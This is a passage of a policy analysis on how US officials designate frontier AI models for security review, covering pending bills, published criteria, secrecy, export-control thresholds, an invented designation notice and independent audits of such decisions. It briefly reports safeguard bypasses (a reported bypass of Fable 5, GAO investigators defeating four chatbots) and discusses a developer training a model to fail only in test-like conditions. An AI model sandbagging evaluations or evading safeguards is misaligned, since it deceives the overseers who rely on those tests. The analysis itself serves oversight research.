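Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes giving the government the power to hold up model releases. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that such powers expand. China began registering algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments of public chatbots in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they found a model's answers politically acceptable, which turned registration into licensing. An American official might start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. A company losing revenue every day its release was delayed would find it hard to refuse.

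Loesel wrote in May about a White House plan to review models before release, not about these bills. His argument applies most directly to approval systems, where a model stays off the market until officials approve it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model without permission, and the Secretary can stop it only after finding a danger. The Chinese example also does not show that the United States would follow the same path, since American companies can sue and Congress can investigate.

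Still, the bill lets one political appointee halt a model's development as well as its release, without the Under Secretary's agreement. Even an order that Commerce later withdrew could make a developer lose weeks of training and miss an important launch. Merely threatening an order might win concessions that outsiders never hear about. Khan raises a related concern about OpenAI's proposal, that audits and tests could become a burden on a start-up just as it reaches the frontier.

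Loesel proposed continuing to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests instead. That proposal was more persuasive before June, when officials intervened twice without a new statute. The government already has a choke point, and its limits are mostly unwritten. A narrow law could reduce the danger he describes, provided it also closes off the informal routes.

### The bills after the November elections

The Great American AI Act drew opposition within hours of its release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it, and unions and consumer groups objected to overriding state laws. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote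 on a combined bill in December. No vote was known to have taken place by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats won both houses in November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This improves Trahan's position because she can seek votes without accepting all of Obernolte's terms. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, will also help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen House members.

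The larger obstacle is President Trump, who in September rejected AI companies' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, an advocate for stronger rules, sets out how many votes a law would need. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, which means at least 11 Republican senators and, by Lau and colleagues' count, up to 31 House Republicans.

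Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the rules. He sees signs that incident reporting and kill switches might attract large majorities in both parties, and suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Trump could still veto such a bill, but he would have to reject everything else in it.

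## What the public would need to know: purpose, scope and rules

The table compares the six cases, with a separate row for each of the two June interventions. It uses the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, to represent the bills.

| Case | Purpose | Trigger | Decider | Consequence | Published criteria | Published outcomes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, 2023–25 | Defence-industry survey; weapons, hacking, loss of control | Over 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology) | None; developers did the sum | Reports to Commerce | Yes | No | None in the order |
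| EU systemic-risk category | Large-scale harm of many kinds | Over 10^25 operations, or the Commission's initiative | Nobody, or the Commission | Testing, risk management, security, incident reports | Yes, but seven criteria have no weights | Required list not found | Objection, reassessment, EU courts |
| UK AISI and CAISI tests | Learning what models can do | Access, mostly voluntary | None; no designation | A written finding | Methods, in part | UK AISI yes; CAISI stopped | None |
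| Covered frontier model | Mainly cyber defence | A developer's request | NSA Director | Early access for government, then for trusted partners | No | No | None |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security, without detail | A reported bypass | Commerce Secretary | Licence for foreign use; both models offline | No | Through Anthropic and the press | Licence application; little court review |
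| Request on GPT-5.6 | Not stated | Probably hacking ability | White House offices, reportedly | Limited preview | No | Through OpenAI and the press | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Preventing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Over 10^26 operations, then a finding of imminent risk | Commerce Secretary | Suspension or restriction | Yes | Provisional orders may stay unpublished | Hearing, then a court |

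Governments have mostly published their criteria where they rely on training compute, a measure that leaves officials little to decide. Where officials judge what a model can do, outsiders usually know neither the standard nor the result. UK AISI is the main exception, but it has no power to designate models. No government in these cases has published both its criteria for designating models and the decisions it made under them. The public learned about the June interventions largely because the two companies announced them. If a developer had quietly postponed a model that nobody had heard of, the public would not have known.

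A mechanism is publicly legible when outsiders can learn its purpose, scope and rules well enough to predict and criticise its decisions. Officials don't have to publish everything to achieve this, just as a driver can predict a speeding fine without knowing where the cameras are. Legibility doesn't guarantee accuracy, because officials following excellent published rules can still misread a test, and only somebody with access to the evidence could find that out.

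Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, proposed a practical test in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, but thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the American framework:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
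- Who chooses the organisations that get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

### Purpose: the harm, and what officials must ignore

Section 1 of Executive Order 14409 commits the government to hardening public and private computer systems, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and building up the country's advanced AI capabilities. These aims can lead to different decisions about the same model. An official who wanted to harden hospital networks would give hospitals early access to a model that is good at hacking. One who feared theft would give it to as few organisations as possible, and one who wanted to build up American capabilities might offer it to the intelligence agencies first. The order does not rank the aims, so officials could cite it to defend any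 of these decisions.

A useful statement of purpose would name a harm and the people it threatens. It would also rule out improper uses of the power, such as designating a model as a hacking risk because officials dislike its political answers or because its developer is in a dispute over a military contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. A published rule against unrelated concessions would at least give developers something to cite when they refused.

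The exclusions should also cover the government's own use of the model, such as collecting flaws for espionage. Axios reported that the framework would require high-security storage and detailed logs of who had access. Logs can help an investigator find out who opened a model, but not what that person could lawfully do with it.

Not everyone agrees on what these reviews are for. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that their most basic objective is public trust. On this view, an evaluation gives people a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, so a secret one is useless. This seems too strong for the American order. If the NSA found flaws in hospital software and suppliers repaired them, the order would have achieved much of its purpose even if the public never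 heard about it.

But people may still take a completed review as a certificate of safety, especially if the government rewards developers by letting them advertise it, a possibility De Mooy raises. Such advertising would mislead customers. A review of hacking ability doesn't assess risks from pathogens, and the invented model Marlin would have avoided designation with a score of 9 even though it had taken over nine networks. The statement of purpose should therefore specify what a completed review does not certify. It should also specify whether a developer could still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its false safety claim, a question Londoño raises.

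### Scope: capabilities, versions and systems

Executive Order 14409 refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" without dividing them into kinds. De Mooy wants the government to produce an unclassified list of the kinds that can lead to designation. This is feasible, since OpenAI's public definition of its Critical level describes the hacking abilities in ordinary words without revealing a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

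A designation also has to specify which version of a model it covers. Officials could identify the version exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file of weights, which changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. But if the designation covered only that hash, a developer could escape it by making a trivial change. It would be better to cover the tested version and everything the developer later trains from it, until a new test shows that the dangerous ability has gone. Further training can also add a dangerous ability to a model that officials have already cleared, so De Mooy wants them to look for significant changes after the main training as well.

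The rules must also specify whether a designation applies to the model's weights or to the product that customers use. If the main concern is theft, officials should treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because both use the same underlying model and anyone who stole it could remove the safeguards. If the concern is misuse by customers, the safeguards matter, and officials need to decide on each product separately.

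The public needs to know when any exemption for open-weight models begins. The American framework reportedly exempts these models, while De Mooy would have the assessment consider how a developer releases a model. If a promise to publish the weights is enough for an exemption, a developer can avoid review by promising and then delaying. Starting the exemption at publication would let officials review the model beforehand, while a review is still useful.

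The order also leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. It ties the government's 30 days of access to a planned release to trusted partners, and a developer that kept a model for its own engineers would plan no such release. The model could still do harm, as the unintended attacks during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed. A rule could cover internal use from the moment a model can reach the internet or staff outside the testing team can run it.

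De Mooy's broadest criticism is that current policies assess models one at a time, although danger increasingly comes from systems in which several models share information and use tools. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each of three models succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a different stage and 20 per cent of the time at the other two. If the stages are independent, any one model completes the attack 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6 per cent of the time, which would not alarm testers who examined the models separately. A system that uses the best model for each stage succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 per cent of the time.

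De Mooy would extend designation to these systems and hold both the people who assemble them and the models' developers accountable. She is probably right about the danger, but her proposal is hard to turn into a rule because twenty models allow 1,140 combinations of three, and a customer can assemble one in an afternoon and change it the next day. It would be more practical to test each new model with the best public models as helpers. De Mooy accepts that the review process doesn't have to solve this problem, only acknowledge it.

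### Rules: thresholds, deadlines and appeals

Because the benchmark is classified, the law firm Latham & Watkins tells developers of models with significant hacking ability to expect to have to ask the government whether those models are covered. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that officials could also widen or narrow the review without public notice or consultation. If they changed the secret threshold, a model that was not designated in May might qualify in June, even though neither the model nor the order had changed. Officials could prevent most of the confusion by publishing the date of each change, even if they kept the threshold secret.

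Officials could also publish the standard of evidence, another of De Mooy's requests. It would state how confident testers must be and who bears the burden of proof, and neither rule would help an attacker.

De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review its model. A published compute threshold can make this possible. The developer still can't predict whether the model will then be designated, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. De Mooy calls compute a screen rather than a definition of risk, and would combine any such screen with tests of dangerous capabilities, incident reports and information about how widely developers deploy their models.

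She proposes a maximum review period, after which release would be the default. To continue a restriction, the government would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its reasons. The obvious danger is that reviewers miss a dangerous capability because they lack staff, or because the developer hands over its files slowly and waits for the deadline.

American export controls already include a workable rule for deadlines. For some encryption products, an exporter may go ahead 30 days after submitting a complete classification request unless the Commerce Department objects. Days that officials spend waiting for missing information don't count. If Calder submitted Marlin under this rule on 1 June, the deadline would be 1 July. If officials asked for missing test logs on 10 June and received them on 20 June, the deadline would move to 11 July.

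Release by default suits a model that the developer can still withdraw, but it is much riskier for open weights. A legislature could reasonably require officials to make an explicit decision before a developer publishes the weights of a model that has failed an initial test. It could also fund enough testers for officials to decide on time.

Under De Mooy's proposal, a review would end in one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay while officials collect more evidence, or restriction under an identified legal authority. Officials would have to give written reasons for any of these, based on published standards. Under that rule, officials who wanted a limited preview of GPT-5.6 would have had to explain why. The proposal still needs a limit on renewing delays, since officials could otherwise order one after another.

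The developer would also receive an explanation of the evidence, redacted only narrowly for national security. It would be told how to get the restriction lifted and could appeal to a different government authority. De Mooy describes these as minimum rights in other regulated fields, including export controls, but export controls provide them only in part. When Commerce intends to refuse a licence, it must normally give reasons and let the applicant respond. The applicant can appeal, but only within the department. Anthropic got no reasons in June, when Commerce imposed a new requirement rather than refusing a licence.

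Governments should decide when to lift a designation based on the danger as well as the developer's conduct. A designation meant to give hospitals time for repairs, for example, should end once they have made them.

De Mooy asks for annual unclassified statistics that tell the public how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wants unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction. Suppose an agency reviewed 12 models in a year, designated three and took a median of 29 days. Outsiders would learn that it generally used almost all of its 30 days, but not whether the three models deserved designation. Annual figures may also arrive after the models they cover are obsolete, so quarterly figures would be better.

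De Mooy proposes consequences for failing to report. Officials would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of waivers, and if the failures continued, the scheme would expire unless legislators renewed it. These rules would be stronger than a promise of transparency, but they would probably need a statute, because a president could remove rules set by executive order.

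### Who should count as a trusted partner

Early access can be valuable. A bank that receives a model capable of hacking a month before its rivals can repair its own systems first, and a security company can sell what it learns. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August, with no published rules on who was eligible. She calls the list "industrial policy without accountability" and warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

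The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on function, after consulting the heads of the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It argues that nobody can properly assess an organisation's eligibility without established criteria.

Function-based criteria would presumably depend on what an organisation does rather than whom it knows. For Marlin, a partner might have to run a hospital or power network, or maintain software that one relies on. It might also need staff who can repair flaws within 30 days, secure storage for the results and a record of everyone who uses the model. A rural hospital with no security staff would not qualify despite needing the help most, so the criteria should let its software supplier or a regional service take part on its behalf.

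NIST is a sensible choice to write the criteria because producing public standards is a large part of its work and it has no hacking operations. But it is exposed to politics because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the order on Anthropic. Publishing the criteria, whoever writes them, would help an excluded company show that officials had admitted a rival with the same qualifications. Officials could keep developers' customer lists confidential and still report how many hospitals, banks and power companies they had approved and how many they had refused.

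### The case for secrecy

Developers can train their models for a test once it is published. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, compares AI testing with car safety, where the American government crashes cars, shares the results and sets national standards. Designing a car for a crash test usually makes it safer, but training a model for a hacking test may only make it do badly on that test while leaving the dangerous ability intact.

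This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but the rest of a testing programme can be public. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July NIST started a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, which it keeps from developers. An agency could also publish old questions after replacing them, as examination boards do, so that outsiders could judge their quality. It would have to leave out any that revealed a flaw not yet fixed.

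Developers can also aim just below a published threshold. If Calder knows that Marlin must take over fewer than 10 of 40 networks, it might train Marlin until the model takes over only nine. That is welcome if the training removes the ability, but deceptive if Marlin only learns to fail in conditions that look like a test. However, Calder cannot easily train Marlin to score nine on networks the company has never seen. If the test networks are secret, hiding the threshold as well adds little protection and makes favouritism harder for outsiders to notice.

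Test findings can help attackers more directly. Attackers who read that a model broke into a particular browser know where to look for a flaw. Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal something sensitive when combined. If the NSA designated a model for attacking one type of industrial controller, a foreign intelligence service might infer that the NSA knew how to attack that controller itself. The designation could also alert thieves that the model is worth stealing. These are stronger reasons for secrecy than the fear of gaming, but they justify publishing broad categories and delaying the details, not withholding everything.

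The NSA has published this kind of limited warning. On 2 December 2026, it issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the civilian cybersecurity agency about discoveries by American developers that affect some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The public could learn from the statement that there was a problem and how serious officials thought it was, but a bank could not have used it to decide which systems to replace. Organisations that have to make repairs therefore also need a confidential channel for those details.

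Delay and redaction can work together. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes a GAO report on covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it 33 days later. Readers learned that investigators had bypassed all four platforms' safeguards in less than 12 hours of testing each, but did not learn which prompts the investigators had used.

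Even some critics of the White House accept this much secrecy. Londoño thinks officials should withhold information that could help someone carry out an attack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. The government has withheld much more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies share with the government. The act seems better suited to protecting a company's report of a flaw than instructions on how to request a review.

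### Public thresholds in export control

De Mooy argues that export controls have combined secrecy with predictability for decades. The government published unclassified thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants a similar system for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests.

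The encryption rules fit this description fairly well. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys someone would have to try. For the most common kind of encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock a message, the regulations set the general threshold at more than 56 bits. A company can determine the key length from its own design. For some products above the threshold, it must submit technical details to Commerce, with a copy to the NSA, before it can use the usual exemption from licensing.

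But the public number is less informative than the analogy suggests, because it shows whether the rules cover a product, not whether the product is dangerous. Most modern products use keys of 128 or 256 bits, so nearly all exceed the threshold, and exemptions then free most of them from individual licences.

The rules for advanced chips are more open than De Mooy's description. Since October 2023 they have used a performance score that anyone can calculate:

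score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. The main threshold is 4,800, so selling the A100 to China requires a licence. The formula is public, and a company can apply it without a classified test.

Nvidia's response to the same rules shows that companies do aim below public thresholds. An earlier version, from October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia sold China a chip with slower connections. Commerce dropped that condition a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, which scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 that applied to many other chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas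 data centres, a loophole that Commerce addressed only in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

Still, a chip just under the threshold is slower by the chosen measure, but a model trained to fail a hacking test may be as dangerous as before. A company also chooses key length and chip speed before it makes the product, while hacking ability becomes clear only after training, and even then the score depends partly on how the test is set up.

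The analogy is weaker still for help with biological weapons, because no one can calculate from a model's design how much it would help a novice. A public rule could require testers to compare how novices perform with and without the model, and state how large a difference counts as substantial. Experts would still disagree about some models, and governments should acknowledge this in the rules rather than set a precise number that measures something else.

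Export controls also set a poor example for publishing outcomes. In November the New York Times reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. Lau and colleagues recount that records released by the chairman of a House committee then showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May. The chip thresholds were public, but outsiders had to rely on a newspaper and a congressman to learn how officials had used their discretion. If an AI scheme copied export control, De Mooy would have a better answer to her question about what makes a model covered than to her question about what the public will learn.

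### An invented notice of designation

The notice below shows how little information officials would need to classify. In this version of the Marlin example, the national cyber agency designates the model on 4 May, and the hospitals and power companies begin their 30 days of early access on 11 May. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Marlin 1.2, identified by a hash of its weights; later versions count until tested | Public | Customers must know which product the notice covers |
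| Decider and authority | Head of the national cyber agency, under the network protection law | Public | Courts and legislators can check the power |
| Purpose | Time to repair hospital and power networks; the model's political answers are irrelevant | Public | Outsiders can spot misuse |
| Capability | Taking over such networks without human help | Public | A broad description reveals no method |
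| Trigger | Training run above the legal size | Public | The size is already in the law |
| Threshold and evidence | 10 of 40 test networks; testers may use free tools | Public | The standard should be the same for every developer |
| Result | 11 of 40 with a scanning program, 9 without | Delayed to 10 June; Calder sees it at once | The scanner's role hints at the method |
| Test networks | Full designs and software | Classified | Developers could train on them, and attackers could study them |
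| Flaws found | Details of each flaw | Delayed until repair | Early publication would help attackers |
| Outcome | Limited deployment from 11 May; general release on 10 June | Public | Customers and rivals can plan |
| Partner criteria | Runs or maintains a hospital or power network and meets security rules | Public | Excluded organisations can contest their exclusion |
| Partner names | 212 hospitals and 38 power companies | Numbers public; names delayed to 10 June | Names would show thieves where to find the model |
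| Full reasons | Written findings and test logs | Classified; Calder's cleared staff and the appeal panel may read them | The logs describe unrepaired flaws |
| Appeal | Request a new test from a separate panel by 18 May | Public | Others can see whether Calder used it |
| Removal | Lapses after one year, or earlier if the networks are repaired | Public | The burden should end with the danger |

A notice about an unannounced model would reveal a trade secret and might attract thieves, so the agency could delay the notice until the developer announced the model, with a limit of perhaps 90 days. Without a limit, the agency might never disclose the designation of a model that the developer used only internally.

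Commerce could have filled in most of these fields for Fable 5 on 12 June. Lutnick's letter already contained some of them, and he could have added the harm, the standard of evidence and an end date without helping an attacker. The details of Amazon's method needed protection, at least until Anthropic had trained its new classifier.

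## The case for independent audit of designations

The invented notice about Marlin would let outsiders check whether the national cyber agency had followed its published rules. But because the test logs are classified, they would still have to take the agency's word that Marlin took over 11 of the 40 test networks. In a designation audit, a body independent of whoever made the government's designations examines whether they were correct and consistent. There is no public sign that any government has arranged one. Under recent laws and agreements, auditors check companies instead.

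### Auditing a developer and auditing the government

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor of Calder would check whether the company had run the tests it promised and kept Marlin's weights secure. A designation auditor would check whether the agency's testers had followed the rule on free tools and given the same scanner to a rival's model. How careful Calder was does not determine whether the agency judged Marlin correctly.

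The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides only for the first kind of audit. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own.

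California has gone further by regulating the auditors. Under a law enacted on 9 September, the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). A companion law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). These audits and assessments, like the audits Illinois requires of large developers, do not cover federal officials' decisions about a model.

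Companies usually choose and pay their private auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. California's law forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to assign anyone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one only while the audit is under way, so they can start negotiating as soon as it ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditor and company. A publicly funded designation auditor would not need developers' money, but it might need the goodwill of the government whose decisions it examined.

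### Why publication cannot settle whether a classified decision was right

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged publication of the framework for covered frontier models. Developers could then see how to request a review and what the government is looking for, but no one could tell from the framework whether the NSA had tested a particular model properly.

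Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, complained that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot know what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. The NSA could answer the first two points by publishing a document. To prove consistency, it would have to publish the results and logs for every model, but those describe unrepaired flaws, and few readers could interpret the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that transparency alone cannot create justified trust in AI companies because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to understand. The same argument applies at least as strongly to an intelligence agency.

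Published decisions would also reveal little about false negatives, because a developer whose model the agency has wrongly cleared has no reason to complain.

Publication could not have safely settled the dispute over Fable 5, because neither side could responsibly publish Amazon's method while it still worked. An independent tester could have tried the method privately on Fable 5 and on weaker public models such as GPT-5.5, then announced only whether Fable 5 gave substantially more help.

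### The research-centre proposal

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, argued that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA Director both the job of setting the standard for covered frontier models and the job of deciding which models meet it, and that these jobs should be separate. The order's wording is ambiguous about the second job. Liu objects that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch an error.

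Suppose the NSA's benchmark mistakenly counted an attack as a success whenever the target computer crashed, even if the model never gained control of it. An official who checked a model's score against the benchmark would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the benchmark. Experienced testers from another organisation would probably notice that some of the "successful" attacks had achieved nothing an intruder would want.

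Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities and non-profit organisations run these centres under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. The centres can see sensitive government and company information that ordinary contractors cannot, and in return they accept limits on other work. Liu names four:

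- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

All four centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have relationships with the agencies that the order put in charge of the benchmark. They do not rely on developers for funding, so Liu concludes that they have no stake in whether a given model is designated. The centres would assess the models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that an extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

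The centres' existing relationships make them useful but also weaken their independence. The Defense Department sponsors all four, and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA also sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking its own sponsor's benchmark for mistakes. The department is also in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain label. If one of its centres found that an Anthropic model was dangerous, many people would doubt the finding even if it was correct.

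None of this shows that a centre would distort a result. Its staff have professional reputations to protect, and a sponsor that only wanted agreement could get it more easily. But Congress could reduce the doubt by using centres with a different sponsor. The Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, are also federally funded research centres, and they have large computers and staff with security clearances.

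Changing the sponsor would not create more experts. Auditors must understand both machine learning and advanced hacking and hold a high security clearance. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2018 that the Defense Department had trouble with its cybersecurity workforce, well before AI companies began competing for the same people. Some of the few suitable experts may already have helped the NSA build the benchmark, which would make them poor judges of it.

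### How far the comparison with FedRAMP holds

Liu models the division of work on FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. In the traditional process, a cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor, who tests the service against published security requirements. A federal agency then reads the results and decides whether to use the service. ExecutiveGov reported that the programme at one point made outside assessors responsible for an early readiness check that its own office had previously done by reading documents.

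FedRAMP shows that outsiders can gather evidence about sensitive systems while officials still make the decision. AI companies already go through the process themselves. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that Perplexity had become the first company to complete a new, faster version of the process for the class closest to the old "moderate" security level.

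Still, a FedRAMP assessor has an easier task than someone testing whether a model can hack. The assessor checks for safeguards listed in public requirements, such as encryption of stored data. The model tester uses a secret benchmark to look for an ability the model may not have, and cannot conclude much from failing to find it.

The incentives also differ. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company wants approval and pays its assessor, so the assessor is mainly tempted to be lenient. A research centre would work for the government and might be tempted to confirm what officials already suspected. Several agencies can also use the same FedRAMP evidence, and one can refuse a service that another has accepted, whereas no second agency makes its own decision if the NSA misjudges a model.

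Speed is another problem. The traditional FedRAMP process often took more than a year, so the government created a faster one. A research centre could finish within the order's 30 days only if it had the tests, computers and staff ready before the model arrived.

Liu's proposal would also leave the NSA to set the threshold and make the decision, with the centre supplying the evidence. That is an improvement, because officials would find it harder to ignore a written result from another organisation than a doubt raised by their own staff. But the centre's assessment would be part of the decision rather than an audit of it. A different organisation would have to audit the designation, because a centre that had tested Marlin could not later judge its own test impartially. California forbids auditors to evaluate their own work for the same reason.

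### What a designation auditor would do

The auditor would start with a complete register of the agency's decisions, including every model a developer had asked about and every case officials had dropped. The auditor, not the agency, should pick the cases to examine, at least some of them at random, because an agency that chose its own sample could leave out its mistakes without altering any files.

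For each case, the auditor would check whether testers had followed the rules and then repeat some of the tests. Repeating them is probably affordable. If computing cost $25 per million tokens, ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, would cost at most $25,000. Skilled staff would cost more.

A different result on the second test would not by itself prove an error. Marlin took over 11 of 40 networks, or 27.5 per cent. If that is its true success rate, a second test on 40 comparable networks would produce fewer than the required 10 successes about 30 per cent of the time. So the auditor should treat a broken rule, such as the use of a forbidden tool, as an error, but a slightly different score only as additional evidence. A large difference would justify a closer look at how the agency ran the test.

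The auditor would also have to look for models that the agency should have designated but did not. The register covers those that the agency examined and cleared. To find the ones nobody submitted, the auditor could look for models that scored well in public tests but are missing from the register. One such model might be Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones once but would reportedly be exempt because its weights are open. The auditor could report that gap even if officials had applied the exemption correctly. The EU's scientific panel already does part of this job when it sends the Commission an alert about a model.

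An auditor could measure false negatives more directly by trying to get past the agency's tests, as GAO has long done with other government controls. *Investigative Operations* describes how GAO investigators used counterfeit documents to bring radioactive material into the United States across both land borders, and then told the tested agencies about the weaknesses. A designation auditor could arrange for a cooperative developer to submit a model whose hacking ability the auditor had already measured. If the agency cleared several models that should have met the threshold for designation, its tests would need repair.

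To compare companies, the auditor would look for pairs of models with similar scores that the agency had treated differently, and ask why. For example, the agency might have cleared a rival's model after 12 days, without giving a reason, although that model also took over 11 networks. One such pair could have an innocent explanation, such as a lost file, but a run of them, all favouring companies on good terms with the White House, would be much harder to explain.

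An auditor checking for conflicts of interest would examine officials' shares in AI companies, their previous jobs and any offers of future ones. The auditor would also examine the NSA's own interest in using models that are good at hacking, and could check the access logs to find out whether staff who received a model for testing had also used it to collect software vulnerabilities for espionage.

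Finally, the auditor would publish an unclassified opinion, which could describe the agency's conduct without helping an attacker. For an agency that had reviewed 12 models in a year, the auditor might report that it examined all 12 decisions, repeated the tests for five models, and found that the agency had followed its published standard in 11 cases. In the other case, testers had used a tool that the rules did not allow, and the agency ended the designation after a new test. The auditor might also report that it found no unexplained differences in how the agency treated companies, but did not receive the records of one meeting.

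When auditors cannot get the evidence they need, they can issue what accountants call a disclaimer of opinion. If the NSA refused to hand over its logs, the auditor could publish a disclaimer, which would make the refusal public without disclosing any secrets.

### What 20 decisions without an error can show

Suppose an auditor picks 20 decisions at random from a large number and finds no errors. If the agency's true error rate is p, the chance of that result is:

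(1 − p)^20

The highest error rate that the auditor cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

An agency that got nearly 14 per cent of its decisions wrong would therefore pass such an audit about one time in 20. The table gives the limit for other sample sizes.

| Decisions checked, no errors found | Highest error rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
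|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The single figure can hide a weaker result for one kind of error. If the 20 decisions were 5 designations and 15 clearances, with each group treated as its own random sample, the limit would be 45 per cent for false positives and 18 per cent for false negatives. The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the cases it checks. If the auditor notices only half, the overall limit doubles to about 28 per cent.

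Few companies make frontier models, so an agency may take only a few dozen decisions a year, and a sample of 20 would cover a large part of them. If the agency took 40 decisions and the auditor found no errors in a sample of 20, the auditor could rule out more than four errors (10 per cent) among the 40. If the agency took only 12, the auditor could check them all, at least for models in the register.

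### Access and levels of assurance

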